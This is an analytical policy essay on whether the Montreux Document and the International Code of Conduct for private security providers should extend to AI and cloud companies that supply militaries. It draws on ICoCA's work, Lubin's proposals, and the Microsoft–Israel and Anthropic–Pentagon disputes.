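# Should the Montreux Document and the International Code of Conduct cover AI and cloud companies that serve militaries?

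## What the Montreux Document and the Code of Conduct require

In the 2008 Montreux Document, seventeen states restated their legal duties concerning private military and security companies in armed conflict and listed good practices for dealing with these companies. A private military and security company is any business that provides military or security services, whatever it calls itself. The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers ("the Code"), which followed in 2010, is a set of voluntary commitments by companies. The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), a Geneva body of governments, companies and civil society groups, oversees the Code. Both texts are soft law, meaning written standards with no legal force of their own.

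The Montreux Document and the International Code of Conduct were written with armed guards, military trainers and weapons technicians in mind. Armed forces now also buy cloud computing, data analysis and AI models from technology companies, and some lawyers and policy bodies want the same rules, or a similar arrangement, to cover those suppliers. Whether that makes sense depends first on what the two texts contain, and parts of both are broader than their origin in the Iraq war suggests.

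### Contractors in Iraq

By 2007 the United States had roughly as many contractors as troops in and around Iraq. Most cooked, drove, built or translated, but a sizeable minority carried weapons and guarded convoys, buildings and diplomats. Oversight had not kept up. A 2004 order by the American-led occupation authority shielded foreign contractors from Iraqi courts for acts under their contracts, and it was unclear how far American criminal law applied to guards who worked for the State Department rather than the military.

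On 16 September 2007, guards from Blackwater, an American company protecting State Department staff, opened fire on traffic in Nisour Square in Baghdad and killed 17 Iraqi civilians. A jury in Washington convicted four of the guards only in 2014, and President Trump pardoned all four in December 2020.

Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, launched the Montreux talks in early 2006, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The Montreux Document*. Government experts had already met twice before the killings. The talks finished on 17 September 2008, a year and a day after the shooting. The seventeen states included the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Iraq and Afghanistan. According to its *Montreux Document in a Nutshell*, the ICRC worried that armed companies working close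 to combat put local people at extra risk and could themselves come under attack, while states had largely left them without oversight. Only the concern about oversight applies easily to a company that runs data centres.

### Whom the law of war binds

International humanitarian law limits how parties may fight an armed conflict and protects people who are not, or no longer, fighting. It binds states, organised armed groups that are parties to a conflict, and individuals, including civilians, whose acts are closely enough linked to the conflict. For example, a guard who murders a prisoner of war can be guilty of a war crime, while killing a colleague in a private quarrel would be an ordinary murder.

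Companies themselves mostly fall outside this scheme. They are not usually parties to the conflict, and the International Criminal Court can try only individuals. After the Second World War, a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch and his deputy. Tesch's firm had supplied Zyklon B gas to concentration camps, but the firm itself was not on trial.

The Montreux text, which the ICRC published with explanatory notes as *The Montreux Document* (2009), follows this pattern. It says companies must comply with humanitarian and human rights law "imposed upon them by applicable national law", while their personnel must comply with applicable humanitarian law "regardless of their status". The law therefore binds employees directly and companies through national legislation. The explanatory notes go further and treat both companies and personnel as bound, but the seventeen states agreed on the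 numbered statements, which are narrower.

A company's directors and managers may be separately liable for international crimes committed by staff under their effective authority and control if they fail to exercise that control properly. A contract alone does not create this liability.

### The Montreux Document

The definition of a private military and security company depends on what the business does. Military and security services include, "in particular", guarding people, convoys and buildings with armed staff, holding prisoners, training or advising local forces, and the "maintenance and operation of weapons systems". The words "in particular" mean that the list is not exhaustive. The text does not define a weapons system. A contractor who services or flies an armed drone is plainly maintaining or operating one, and a firm that maintains the drone's targeting software arguably is too.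 General computing that a defence ministry rents is not among the examples, but the definition does not exclude it.

The Document then sorts states by their relation to the company. The contracting state hires the company, the territorial state is where it operates, and the home state is where it is registered or incorporated. If the company's main management is in another state, that state is the home state instead. One country can hold two of these positions. The United States was both the contracting and home state for Blackwater, and Iraq was the territorial state. The United States would also have the home state's duties for the largest American cloud companies.

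Contracting, territorial and home states share core duties that already exist in treaties and customary law. Each must, within its power, ensure that the companies respect humanitarian law. It must not encourage or assist violations, must take measures to prevent them, and must use regulation, discipline or the courts to suppress those that occur. Each must also have criminal laws against grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, search for suspects of any nationality, and try them or hand them over for trial. In specific circumstances, human rights law also requires states to prevent and investigate misconduct and to provide remedies for it.

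The contracting state carries more than this. It keeps its own obligations when it outsources a task, and it may not outsource tasks that humanitarian law explicitly reserves for state agents, such as command of a prisoner-of-war camp. It must also see that its contractors know their obligations and have the training to meet them. Hiring a company does not in itself make the state responsible for what the company does. The state becomes responsible, and owes reparation, when the conduct is attributable to it, in particular where:

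- the company's staff belong to its regular armed forces, or to armed units under a command responsible to it;
- the law formally empowers them to exercise governmental authority and they act in that capacity;
- they in fact act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or effective control.

All of this is in the Document's first part, and the second part contains 73 good practices, with 23 for contracting states, 29 for territorial states and 21 for home states. Each set begins with the state deciding which services companies may provide. States should consider whether a service could draw staff into direct participation in hostilities, for which civilians lose their protection from attack.

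The practices for contracting states follow the stages of a contract. Before signing, officials look into the company's earlier work, ownership, any record of serious crime, ability to pay for harm it causes, training, and internal channels for discipline and complaints. They should consider ensuring that the lowest price is not the only criterion. The contract can allow the state to terminate it for breach, require subcontractors to meet equivalent standards, and provide for reparation to people the company harms. During the work, the state should have monitoring bodies that can audit and investigate independently, on-site officials with authority to oversee performance, and the power to veto or remove individual staff.

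Territorial states regulate companies through licences, which they can grant for a limited, renewable period or for a specific service. They can demand a bond that the company forfeits for misconduct, and cap the number of staff and the amount of equipment. They should also tell civilians what rules the companies must follow and how to complain. Home states should consider licensing the export of services, with fines or loss of the licence for companies that break its terms. All three kinds of state should consider corporate criminal responsibility, which would close part of the gap in international law.

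No state has a legal duty to adopt any of the Montreux Document's 73 good practices, and the document says that some will not suit every state. The Swiss foreign ministry now counts 61 states and three international organisations as supporters. States join by writing to the ministry. Since December 2014, supporters have had the Montreux Document Forum for informal exchange between governments and national regulators. The forum has no mandate to inspect anyone.

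### The Code

Companies cannot join the Montreux Document, though the drafters invited them to use it. The Geneva Academy's *The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* describes how the Document prompted people in the industry to think about their own role and then develop their own standard, based on humanitarian and human rights law. Switzerland convened the process, and the Code opened for signature in November 2010. Since then, the Montreux Document has addressed states and the Code has addressed companies. By its own terms, the Code creates no legal obligations or liabilities beyond existing ones, but a client can make it binding by writing it into a contract.

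The version now in force is ICoCA's *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (2021). The 2010 text covered guarding and protection, plus any other activity for which staff had to carry or operate a weapon. ICoCA's *Amendments to The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (2021) widened the list of services to match "current practice and future trends". The list now includes "operating and maintaining weapons systems" and operational and logistical support for armed forces, and it names intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance as examples of such support. Some lawyers think this wording covers technology companies. The amendments also loosened the Code's tie to "complex environments", meaning places where unrest, war or disaster has badly weakened the rule of law. The Code now applies wherever security services carry a risk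 of human rights abuse, violations of humanitarian law or harm to civilians.

Members promise to follow the Code even when a client's contract does not mention it, and to require the same of subcontractors. They will not knowingly enter a contract whose performance would "directly and materially conflict" with the Code or with the law. They will not take part in or seek to benefit from war crimes, torture or other serious crimes, and may not use superior orders or a national emergency as an excuse. They must also report any such crimes they know of or reasonably suspect. Paragraph 25, which is important for technology suppliers, commits members to "reasonable steps" to ensure that nobody uses their goods and services to violate human rights or humanitarian law.

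Much of the rest concerns armed staff. Staff may fire at a person only in self-defence, in defence of others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life. They may guard or question detainees only if a state has hired the company to do so. Companies must vet recruits, train them on each weapon they carry, and write up every incident in which someone uses a weapon. They must also run a grievance procedure open to outsiders and keep enough money or insurance to pay reasonably foreseeable claims for injury, death or damage.

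The Code's promise of due diligence draws on the United Nations' work on business and human rights. Its preamble endorses a UN framework under which states must protect people from abuse by companies, companies must respect human rights, and victims must have access to a remedy. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights turned this framework into detailed guidance in 2011. A company meets its responsibility through human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and answering for harm to people that is linked to its business. This can include harm that a customer does with its products.

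### How ICoCA runs the Code

ICoCA began work in September 2013, according to *Towards an International Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers* (Buzatu, 2015). Buzatu led ICoCA's development. By then, 708 companies had signed the Code. On 20 April 2026, ICoCA had 189 member companies (ICoCA, 2026). The two figures are not directly comparable, because companies that signed in 2010 were declaring their intent, while members pay fees and are subject to monitoring and a complaints process. Even so, most of the early signatories cannot be among today's members.

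Companies take part at one of three levels. Certified members have passed ICoCA's certification. Transitional members have committed to pass it by a deadline. Affiliates have no deadline and no vote, but must still report and accept monitoring. More than half of the 189 companies were certified in April 2026. ICoCA (2025) last gave a full breakdown for the end of October 2025, when it had 85 certified members, 22 transitional members and 70 affiliates, as well as 60 civil society groups and 82 non-voting observers, some of them large clients of security firms.

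Ten governments belong to ICoCA, the body that oversees the Code of Conduct for companies: Australia, Belize, Canada, Norway, Panama, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States and Uruguay. A government must support the Montreux Document before it can join, and about fifty states support the document but have not joined. ICoCA's secretariat told the board in April that years of effort to recruit more governments had brought limited results. It said company membership had grown largely because clients increasingly require certification from bidders in markets such as Iraq and Somalia.

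ICoCA's *Articles of Association* set out how certification works. A company first obtains a certificate under an outside standard that ICoCA's board recognises. It then gives ICoCA the certificate, along with any further information the board wants about the human rights impact of the company's operations, and publicly declares that it will adhere to the Code. Certification lasts three years. It shows that the company's systems and policies meet the Code and that the company is being monitored, but not that its staff behave well.

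To monitor companies' behaviour, the secretariat gathers information from public and other sources, and each company submits a written assessment of its own performance under confidentiality rules. If this raises a concern, the executive director can send a team to the site, as happened at the North Mara mine in Tanzania in December 2024. The board can then set a deadline for corrective action and must begin suspension proceedings if the company does not take that action in time.

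According to ICoCA's *Registering a Complaint*, complaints may come from anyone who has suffered harm or has reason to believe that a breach of the Code has occurred or is about to occur. The secretariat normally refers the complainant to the company's grievance procedure first, and examines that procedure if the complainant says it is unfair, inaccessible or useless. The board may recommend corrective action or mediation and can suspend or expel a company that will not cooperate, but it cannot order compensation.

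Either text could be revised to cover new kinds of supplier. The states behind the Montreux Document said they were ready to revise it "to take into account new developments". An amendment to the Code needs two-thirds of the members voting in each of ICoCA's three groups, so the security companies could block an extension that governments and civil society both wanted.

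## The case for covering AI and cloud companies

Some supporters of covering technology companies, mainly at ICoCA, hold that the Code already applies to any whose work amounts to a security service. Others think the Code misses the companies that matter most and needs new text. Both groups write almost entirely about the Code and mention the Montreux Document only in passing.

### The argument that the Code already applies

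ICoCA made the first claim in a July 2025 policy brief, *Ensuring Responsible Security in the Digital Age*, a condensed version of a research report of the same title by Vincent Bernard, ICoCA's senior policy adviser. The argument starts from the Code's definition of a security company as any company "whose business activities include the provision of Security Services", "irrespective of how such company describes itself". A firm that runs surveillance for an army therefore cannot escape the definition by calling itself a software business.

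The list of security services is also not exhaustive, since they "include but are not limited to" the ones named. ICoCA adds that the Code regulates services, however a company delivers them. On this view, a company that replaces its analysts with an AI model is still providing intelligence, which is on the list. ICoCA concludes that technology companies selling intelligence, surveillance or cybersecurity are security companies under the Code. Its examples of technology companies in the security market include Palantir, which sells AI-assisted data analysis to governments, and SpaceX and Microsoft, which supplied Ukraine's armed forces with intelligence or communications technology.

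ICoCA then turns to paragraph 25 (which it calls Article 25), the promise about how others use a member's goods and services. It gives the example of a company that gathers personal data through surveillance, which must try to ensure that its client does not use the data to discriminate against people. For an AI supplier, whose staff never confront anyone, paragraph 25 would matter far more than the Code's many rules on the use of force.

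The argument works well for intelligence and surveillance, because the Code names them. It is weaker for cybersecurity. ICoCA reasons that cybersecurity services in war come under the Code because humanitarian law governs them and members must obey humanitarian law. But a duty to obey a body of law does not make everything that law governs a security service. Humanitarian law also governs field hospitals, for example, and they are not security services. ICoCA's members did not treat the question as settled when they revised the Code's list of services in 2021, and left cybersecurity for further consultation. Cloud computing is not on the list either, and the listed services offer little guidance on a company that only rents out storage or processing power. The research report leaves open whether governance should extend to industries that produce security technology as well as those that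 use it.

ICoCA did this work with ICT4Peace, a Geneva think tank, with funding from the Swiss and British foreign ministries. In 2024 the researchers made field visits and held interviews and workshops with more than 50 experts, security companies and civil society groups. They presented their recommendations to 20 experts in Geneva in March 2025. The share of ICoCA companies advertising at least one digital service rose from 68.5% in 2022 (according to an ICT4Peace study) to 100% in 2024 (according to ICoCA's own check of company websites). Nearly 70% of 64 certified companies advertised surveillance or remote monitoring, and the number offering cybersecurity rose from 10 to at least 25.

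New members may explain part of the change, since ICoCA grew from 92 to 154 companies over the same two years. The share offering cybersecurity rose only from about 11% to 16%, and a vehicle-tracking app was enough to count as a digital service. More importantly, the figures cover only existing ICoCA members, most of which are guarding companies that have adopted technology. They are good evidence that those companies need guidance, but they add almost nothing to the case for bringing AI developers under the Code, or to the case against it.

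In November 2024 ICoCA and ICT4Peace released a twelve-part toolkit on topics including the collection, storage and destruction of data, surveillance, algorithmic bias, workers' rights and complaints. It advises companies to collect only the data a task requires, audit AI systems for bias, and keep a human in charge of critical decisions. The toolkit meets a need, since ICoCA's fieldwork suggests that most security companies lack the knowledge to use advanced technology responsibly. But ICoCA's *Advanced Technologies* presents it as help for security companies, of all sizes, and they are its intended users.

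The argument from function has a more basic limit. The definition determines who counts as a security company, but the Code's duties fall only on "Member and Affiliate Companies". A company takes them on by joining ICoCA or by signing a contract that includes the Code. Palantir could therefore fit the definition and still have no duties under paragraph 25. Galvin (2025), ICoCA's head of communications, accepts this when he writes that software developers, data analytics firms and AI start-ups offer services "squarely within the scope of the Code" while operating outside the usual oversight.

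The argument has a more modest effect. If it is right, a technology company could join ICoCA, and a customer could insist that it do so, without anyone amending the Code. Customers already do this with security companies. Every security company working on the East African Crude Oil Pipeline, in which TotalEnergies is a partner, must belong to ICoCA. A defence ministry could put the same condition in a software tender.

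### The argument that the Code needs new text

Some of the experts ICoCA consulted in March 2025 doubted that the current wording was enough. According to ICoCA's workshop summary, *Technology, Accountability and Governance* (2025), the definition of security services may be too narrow because it does not mention cloud providers or app developers, and because its focus on the use of a service leaves out most of a product's development period.

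The most developed proposal for change is in *AI Broke the Code* by Asaf Lubin, a law professor at Indiana University. He writes about the Code, not the Montreux Document, and asks for three changes.

Lubin would start by changing the definition of security services, which he thinks still assumes that danger comes from armed people on the ground. Modern armies find and strike targets with the help of cloud platforms, satellite operators, data centres and encryption firms. Their role is indirect but, he argues, "no less consequential". His main example is Anduril, an American defence technology company whose Lattice software combines data from many sensors to detect threats. Some of Anduril's work probably already counts as operational support for armed forces, but products that pass between commercial, police and military customers are harder to classify. Lubin would therefore define security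 services by their effects, and he suggests 2020 US State Department guidance on products with surveillance capabilities as a starting point. He offers no draft wording, and a definition by effects would need a cut-off, because it could otherwise cover the electricity companies that power an army's servers.

Lubin's next proposed change would place duties on companies at the design stage, so that the Code governs how they conceive, develop and train their products. He argues that Paragraph 25 assumes a simple chain from a finished product to a customer's violation. With AI and surveillance tools, developers make thousands of earlier choices that shape how the tool behaves on the battlefield and whether anyone can audit or restrain it. Duties that apply only once a customer uses the tool may therefore come too late.

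Part of this might not need new text. Paragraph 25 also commits members to take reasonable steps so that their goods and services are not "derived from" violations. Lubin thinks those words could cover an AI model trained on unlawfully gathered data, and could even justify making the company delete the model. ICoCA's research report records a milder idea from the March workshop, a new rule requiring companies to check that any new weapon, method or technology is lawful before they deploy it. That rule would be easier to write, but the company deploying the tool would do the check after the tool's developers had made most of the choices that worry Lubin.

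His last change concerns digital rights in wartime. A promise not to help anyone break the law is unclear where the law itself is unclear, as Lubin finds it is here. The treaties on armed conflict barely address privacy, data protection or cybersecurity. Concepts such as "attack" are hard to apply to commercial services spread across many computers. States also struggle to apply their legal reviews of new weapons to decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend options, such as possible targets, to a human who decides. Human rights law protects privacy but lets governments restrict that protection for national security.

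Lubin and ICoCA disagree about paragraph 23 of the Code, which bars members from using war or a national emergency as an excuse. In its research report, ICoCA takes this to mean that members may not depart from any part of the Code in those circumstances. Lubin thinks it covers only serious crimes, so a company could still cite national security to justify a lesser intrusion on digital rights. His reading seems closer to the text, which ties the ban on excuses to a list of crimes. If he is right, the Code protects people least from the harms that AI and cloud companies are most likely to cause. A voluntary code cannot settle what the treaties mean, but it could hold its members to a stricter standard than the treaties do.

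Privacy International, a campaign group based in London, treats companies that provide surveillance for military or security purposes as private military and security companies. It does so in *PI's recommendations to amend draft instrument on private military and security companies*, which concerns a proposed UN treaty, not the Code. In March 2026, it argued in a submission to the UN Working Group on mercenaries that such companies depend partly on AI developers and cloud providers. The Working Group, a panel of independent experts, had asked for evidence on topics including "Cloud, Data, and Platforms" in its call for submissions in Small Wars Journal (2025).

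A company that security companies depend on is not necessarily a security company itself. If Privacy International's point about dependence were applied to the Code, the obvious tool would be members' duty to hold their subcontractors to the same standards. That duty could cover a cloud provider that sells to a security company, but it would not cover one that sells directly to an army, which is the case that worries Lubin.

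Other supporters would rather have a similar arrangement than the same rules. ICoCA's research report cites a 2019 call by David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, for states, companies and civil society to share oversight of the private surveillance industry, with ICoCA as a model. It also cites a 2024 report by the Geneva Centre for Security Sector Governance and Transparency International, which recommended building on both the Montreux Document and the Code. Both recommendations were about surveillance companies, though their reasoning may also apply to general cloud computing.

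### An illustration: a ministry buys storage and targeting software

To see how far the present texts would go, suppose a defence ministry rents cloud storage and buys a decision-support system from a foreign company, then uses both in a war. The ministry's country is the contracting state, and the company's country is the home state. Suppose too that both governments accept that the company is a private military and security company, though it is doubtful that supplying storage makes it one.

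Under the Montreux good practices, the ministry would first ask whether the job could draw the company's staff into direct participation in hostilities. The risk looks low for the technicians who keep the storage running. It is much higher for engineers who adjust the targeting software during operations, and the ministry might reserve that task for its own personnel. The Document gives no test for when software work amounts to direct participation.

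The background checks that come next apply easily to a technology supplier. But they cover the company and its people, and give the ministry no guidance on testing the product itself, such as measuring how often the system mistakes a civilian for a fighter.

The contract's standards for subcontractors would presumably cover any third company whose AI model is part of the system. A clause on reparation to people the company harms is harder to apply. Suppose the system wrongly recommends a house as a target, an officer approves the strike, and a family dies. The Document does not establish whether the company or the ministry harmed them when the company only advises and the state carries out the strike.

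Monitoring has the same problem. Officials could audit the system's record of recommendations and have an engineer removed from the project, but the good practices assume that the state is supervising a contractor who might do wrong. Here the ministry's own officers choose the targets, so the ministry would largely be auditing itself.

The home state may be better placed, because it has legal power over the company without being its customer. It could use an export licence to set conditions about the buyer, which is probably the most useful Montreux practice for technology suppliers. But it is unclear how this would work if the servers stayed in the home state and foreign officers logged in from abroad. The company may not have exported anything, and the territorial state could be either the country where the servers are or the country where the war is being fought.

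Paragraph 25 would apply only if the company had joined ICoCA or the ministry had written the Code into the contract. The Code does not list the "reasonable steps" that the company would then owe. For the decision-support system, they might include:

- examining the ministry's record before the sale;
- teaching officers how often the system is wrong;
- keeping a log of its recommendations;
- reserving a right to suspend the service.

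Storage is a harder case because the company may be holding encrypted files that it cannot read. The text does not specify whether asking customers questions before the sale is then enough, or whether the company should turn away customers it cannot monitor. It also does not specify whether a company must cut off an army in the middle of a war because it suspects a violation.

Another gap is that Paragraph 25 covers only violations of the law. A strike that kills civilians because of a software error may be lawful if the officers took the precautions the law requires, and the paragraph would then not apply, however badly the company had built the system. Lubin's design-stage duties would fill this gap, which is perhaps the best argument for writing new text instead of reading the old text generously.

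### What ICoCA has done since 2025

ICoCA's strategic plan for 2024–2030 includes a goal of setting standards for new technologies and "integrating these into the International Code of Conduct". To that end, the July 2025 policy brief recommended that ICoCA create "relevant pathways" for technology companies that provide security services to join, that it build the capacity to monitor them, and that it start a project to revise the Code.

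People inside the process had doubts from the start. The March 2025 workshop summary questions whether "chasing" technology companies by amending the Code would work, given how fast the technology changes, and raises the lighter option of updating the indicators that ICoCA uses to judge compliance. Bernard (2025), who wrote the research report, said that same month that "for the time being, ICoCA does not reach out to tech companies" and that it had not yet developed the capacity to engage with them.

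ICoCA has made little formal progress on technology since then. In October 2025 the board sent three amendments to the December general assembly, according to ICoCA's minutes (2026). They dealt with discrimination, the terminology for use-of-force policies, and ways of publicising complaint procedures. None concerned technology. In November the secretariat described the amendments as non-substantive, and the minutes of that meeting (2026) list Ukraine, maritime security, Southeast Asia and critical minerals as the priority areas. The minutes for April 2026 contain no item on technology companies or on revising the Code for technology. ICoCA has not dropped the subject, however. On a visit to Nigeria in February 2026, its staff discussed responsible technology use and surveillance with national officials and others, according to the *ICoCA Newsletter January March 2026* (2026).

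Some companies could join ICoCA as non-voting observers without any amendment. Observer status is open to clients of security companies and to businesses that provide "services or other support" to them, which could include a cloud provider. Observers have few obligations. They submit a statement of support, and in April 2026 the ICoCA secretariat confirmed that no terms of reference for them existed, though it suggested that the board consider a reporting requirement. Security companies cannot be observers, however, and ICoCA reads the Code as counting technology companies that sell surveillance or intelligence services as security companies. Those companies would have to join as affiliates or members and accept monitoring.

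ICoCA's 2025 research report identified three of the largest suppliers, Palantir, Microsoft and SpaceX, as non-members. Neither the board minutes from October 2025 to April 2026 nor the newsletter for early 2026 records a large AI or cloud company joining. The newsletter names six companies that joined between January and March 2026, from Iraq, Panama, Egypt, Ghana and Haiti. Judging by their names, all six are guarding or security firms.

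## The objection that the rules do not fit technology suppliers

Supporters of covering technology companies, whether they would reinterpret the Code or amend it, assume that supplying software to an army is enough like supplying guards for similar rules to work. One reason to doubt this is that engineers do different work from guards. It may also not be a company's place to judge a government, and the company may have no way of knowing how the government uses its product. Most of these doubts come from people debating weapons makers or AI contracts, who were usually not writing about the Code or the Montreux Document.

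### Engineers and guards do different work

In *Outsourcing Military AI to Private Tech Companies* (July 2026), Mouratidi, a doctoral researcher at the Swedish Defence University, compares companies that build military AI with private security contractors and with makers of conventional weapons. She thinks the Code arguably covers AI companies already, as providers of operational support to armed forces, but her comparison also contains good material for arguing the opposite.

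A security company answers mainly for what its guards do in the field. An AI company makes its most important decisions in an office, often in peacetime, when it chooses the data, the software architecture and what the user sees on the screen. If it supplies a decision-support system, its staff need never use force, but they influence how officers see the battlefield and therefore which people and buildings come up as possible targets.

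The law of war has a test for how close a civilian is to the fighting. Direct participation in hostilities is conduct so closely tied to the fighting that a civilian who engages in it loses protection from attack for as long as it lasts. No treaty defines it. The ICRC uses three conditions, all of which an act must meet, and Greipl, D’Cunha and colleagues (2025), in *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations*, applied them to digital work:

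- the act is likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction among people and objects that the law protects from attack;
- it causes that harm directly, or is an integral part of a coordinated military operation that does;
- its specific purpose is to help one party to the conflict at another's expense.

Someone who supplies exact coordinates for a planned strike can meet all three criteria. Making and selling weapons does not meet them, and Greipl and colleagues treat making and selling malware the same way. Lawyers disagree about some cases in between. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts could not agree about a developer who supplies malware knowing that the customer will use it in an attack, but not knowing the target. Mouratidi concludes that for AI companies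 the question does not arise while engineers design a product in peacetime, and that maintenance during a war may still not meet the criteria. Only "forward deployed engineers", who set up and adjust the software alongside the customer, could plausibly meet them.

On this evidence AI developers look more like weapons makers, which states control through export licences, than like armed guards. But direct participation in hostilities is the wrong test of who needs rules of conduct, because it determines whom an enemy may lawfully attack. The Montreux Document and the Code both cover plenty of contractors' work that does not meet that test, such as guarding a warehouse against thieves.

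As a counterpoint, Mouratidi also argues that military AI is more like a service than a product, which brings its suppliers closer to security contractors. Armies now mostly use "frozen" models, which do not learn in the field, so people must keep checking their performance, collecting feedback and retraining them as the war changes. Some states would prefer to take over this maintenance after the sale but admit that they lack the expertise. Armies have also begun to buy a basic working version and develop it further with the supplier. This kind of service is not entirely new, since IBM reportedly posted 250 employees to Southeast Asia during the Vietnam War to install and maintain data-processing equipment for the American military.

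The counterpoint is stronger for targeting software than for cloud storage. Storage is also a continuing service, but a company can rent an army the same storage it rents to a supermarket, without adapting it to the war or sending anyone to help. The comparison with contractors seems sound for software that a supplier keeps adjusting during operations. The main misfit is that the Code barely covers design, a gap that Lubin's design-stage duties would address.

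### A company judging a government

Arms manufacturers have long resisted the idea that they should examine what their government customers do. Geneva Academy's March 2026 white paper, *The Arms Trade and International Law*, records two of their arguments. One is the "sovereign client" argument, that a company cannot and should not carry out due diligence on a state. The other is that governments already license arms exports, and that licensing should be the only check. Together, these arguments would free a company with a valid licence from any responsibility for what customers do with its products. The industry is more willing to examine its supply chains, for example for forced labour in the supply of raw materials.

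The white paper names no company that made these arguments, and the seminar brought together researchers, lawyers and campaigners, so this is the industry's case as its critics describe it. The industry could make a stronger case, because voters can remove a government but not a company's directors, and a supplier rarely sees the intelligence behind a military decision. These are good reasons not to give suppliers a veto over how a country fights, but much weaker reasons for requiring a supplier to sell, or for it to sell without asking questions.

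Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company should respect human rights whether or not the states it deals with meet their own obligations, and a sale can be legal without meeting that standard. The principles count state bodies among the business relationships that a company must examine, so due diligence covers sovereign customers too. A government licence permits the sale but is not evidence that the company has assessed the risk to people.

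The licensing argument is weaker still for AI and cloud services. Export controls apply to military AI in principle, as Mouratidi notes, but its algorithms, data and models come from civilian and military organisations in several countries. If no licence covers a service, the supplier cannot say that the state has already checked it. Even where a licence exists, judges may be reluctant to examine it. Participants at the Geneva Academy seminar cited British and Dutch cases in which challenges to arms exports failed because courts left the matter to the government.

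Some technology companies already judge governments. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), wrote, "Microsoft is not a government or a country. We are a company." He added that every company decides what to offer its customers. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel asked Microsoft for emergency help in rescuing hostages. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company approved some of the requests and refused others.

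Seminar participants also warned of a risk in calling for more due diligence. Some companies now offer their due diligence as a defence against criminal complicity, arguing that it could replace the criminal law's own standards. But to prove that a supplier aided an international crime, as the participants described the law, a prosecutor must show that it contributed substantially to the crime and knew that crimes would follow in the ordinary course of events. A record of careful procedure does not rebut either point, and it could help the prosecution if the company's own assessment had identified the danger. Even so, the white paper reports that the argument is confusing prosecutors.

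An extended Code could make this worse. A technology company accused of complicity might cite its ICoCA certificate in its defence, even though the certificate covers the company's own systems and policies, not what a customer did with its software. ICoCA would need to state clearly that certification is no defence to a criminal charge.

### What a supplier can see and stop

In early 2026, the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a coalition that includes technology companies and civil society groups, held a discussion with its members about government customers at war. Its account, *Human rights due diligence (HRDD) of tech infrastructure services in conflict settings* (2026), accepts that companies may be unable to see how governments use cloud and AI services. A peacetime contract can also become a wartime one without much warning. GNI treats this as a reason for more care before the sale.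 A company should look at the customer's human rights record, ask whether it could prevent misuse, and, as civil society experts recommend, reserve the right to end the contract. Two recent disputes show how much a supplier can find out about a customer's use of its services and what it can do in response.

#### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) said it had found "no evidence to date" that the Israeli military had used its Azure cloud or AI to target or harm people in Gaza. The company had interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm. On 6 August, The Guardian reported that an Israeli unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls gathered through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened a second inquiry, and on 25 September it disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's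 defence ministry.

Microsoft did not read the stored files because it considered that its privacy commitments to customers ruled this out. Its investigators worked from the company's own financial statements, emails and other business records. These contained evidence about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, which supported parts of the newspaper's report. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian had sources with information that Microsoft could not access. The inquiry ended in June 2026 with the same factual findings. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* points out that it ended without anyone having examined what the files contained.

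A shareholder proposal published by IPJC (2026), a faith-based advocacy group, stresses that the newspaper found the misuse and Microsoft's own due diligence did not. The criticism is fair, though the statement in May concerned targeting and harm, and the later allegation concerned surveillance. The episode also weakens the objection, because Microsoft could not see the recordings but already held enough records to act on once it knew what to look for. According to Global Network Initiative, an allegation that names the product, the customer and the harm is much easier to investigate than a general one. Outsiders are often the people who can supply those details, and the Code already requires members to run a grievance procedure open to them.

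Microsoft was also able to stop the service. The suspension may not have stopped the surveillance, because the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud, according to press reports that Microsoft cites. The company still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and AI translation, so refusing one unit seems to have lost it little business. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) describes the suspension as a first step and calls for a review of all the company's business with the Israeli authorities. The digital rights group EFF argued in May 2026 that Google and Amazon, which also serve the ministry, could no longer call such action impossible.

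Microsoft has since promised closer human rights checks before it signs national security contracts, and clearer rules for when changing events require new checks. It has also given employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns and is reviewing how it manages staff security clearances in some countries. That review may matter a good deal, because employees cleared by a foreign government may know things they cannot tell head office. None of these steps requires the company to read a customer's files.

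#### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, knew much more about what its customer wanted. It signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to insert an "any lawful use" clause in AI contracts.

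Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the court's opinion to recount what happened next. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term, and on 26 February it refused. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026) reported that the government more often gives that label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile states.

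The Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it.

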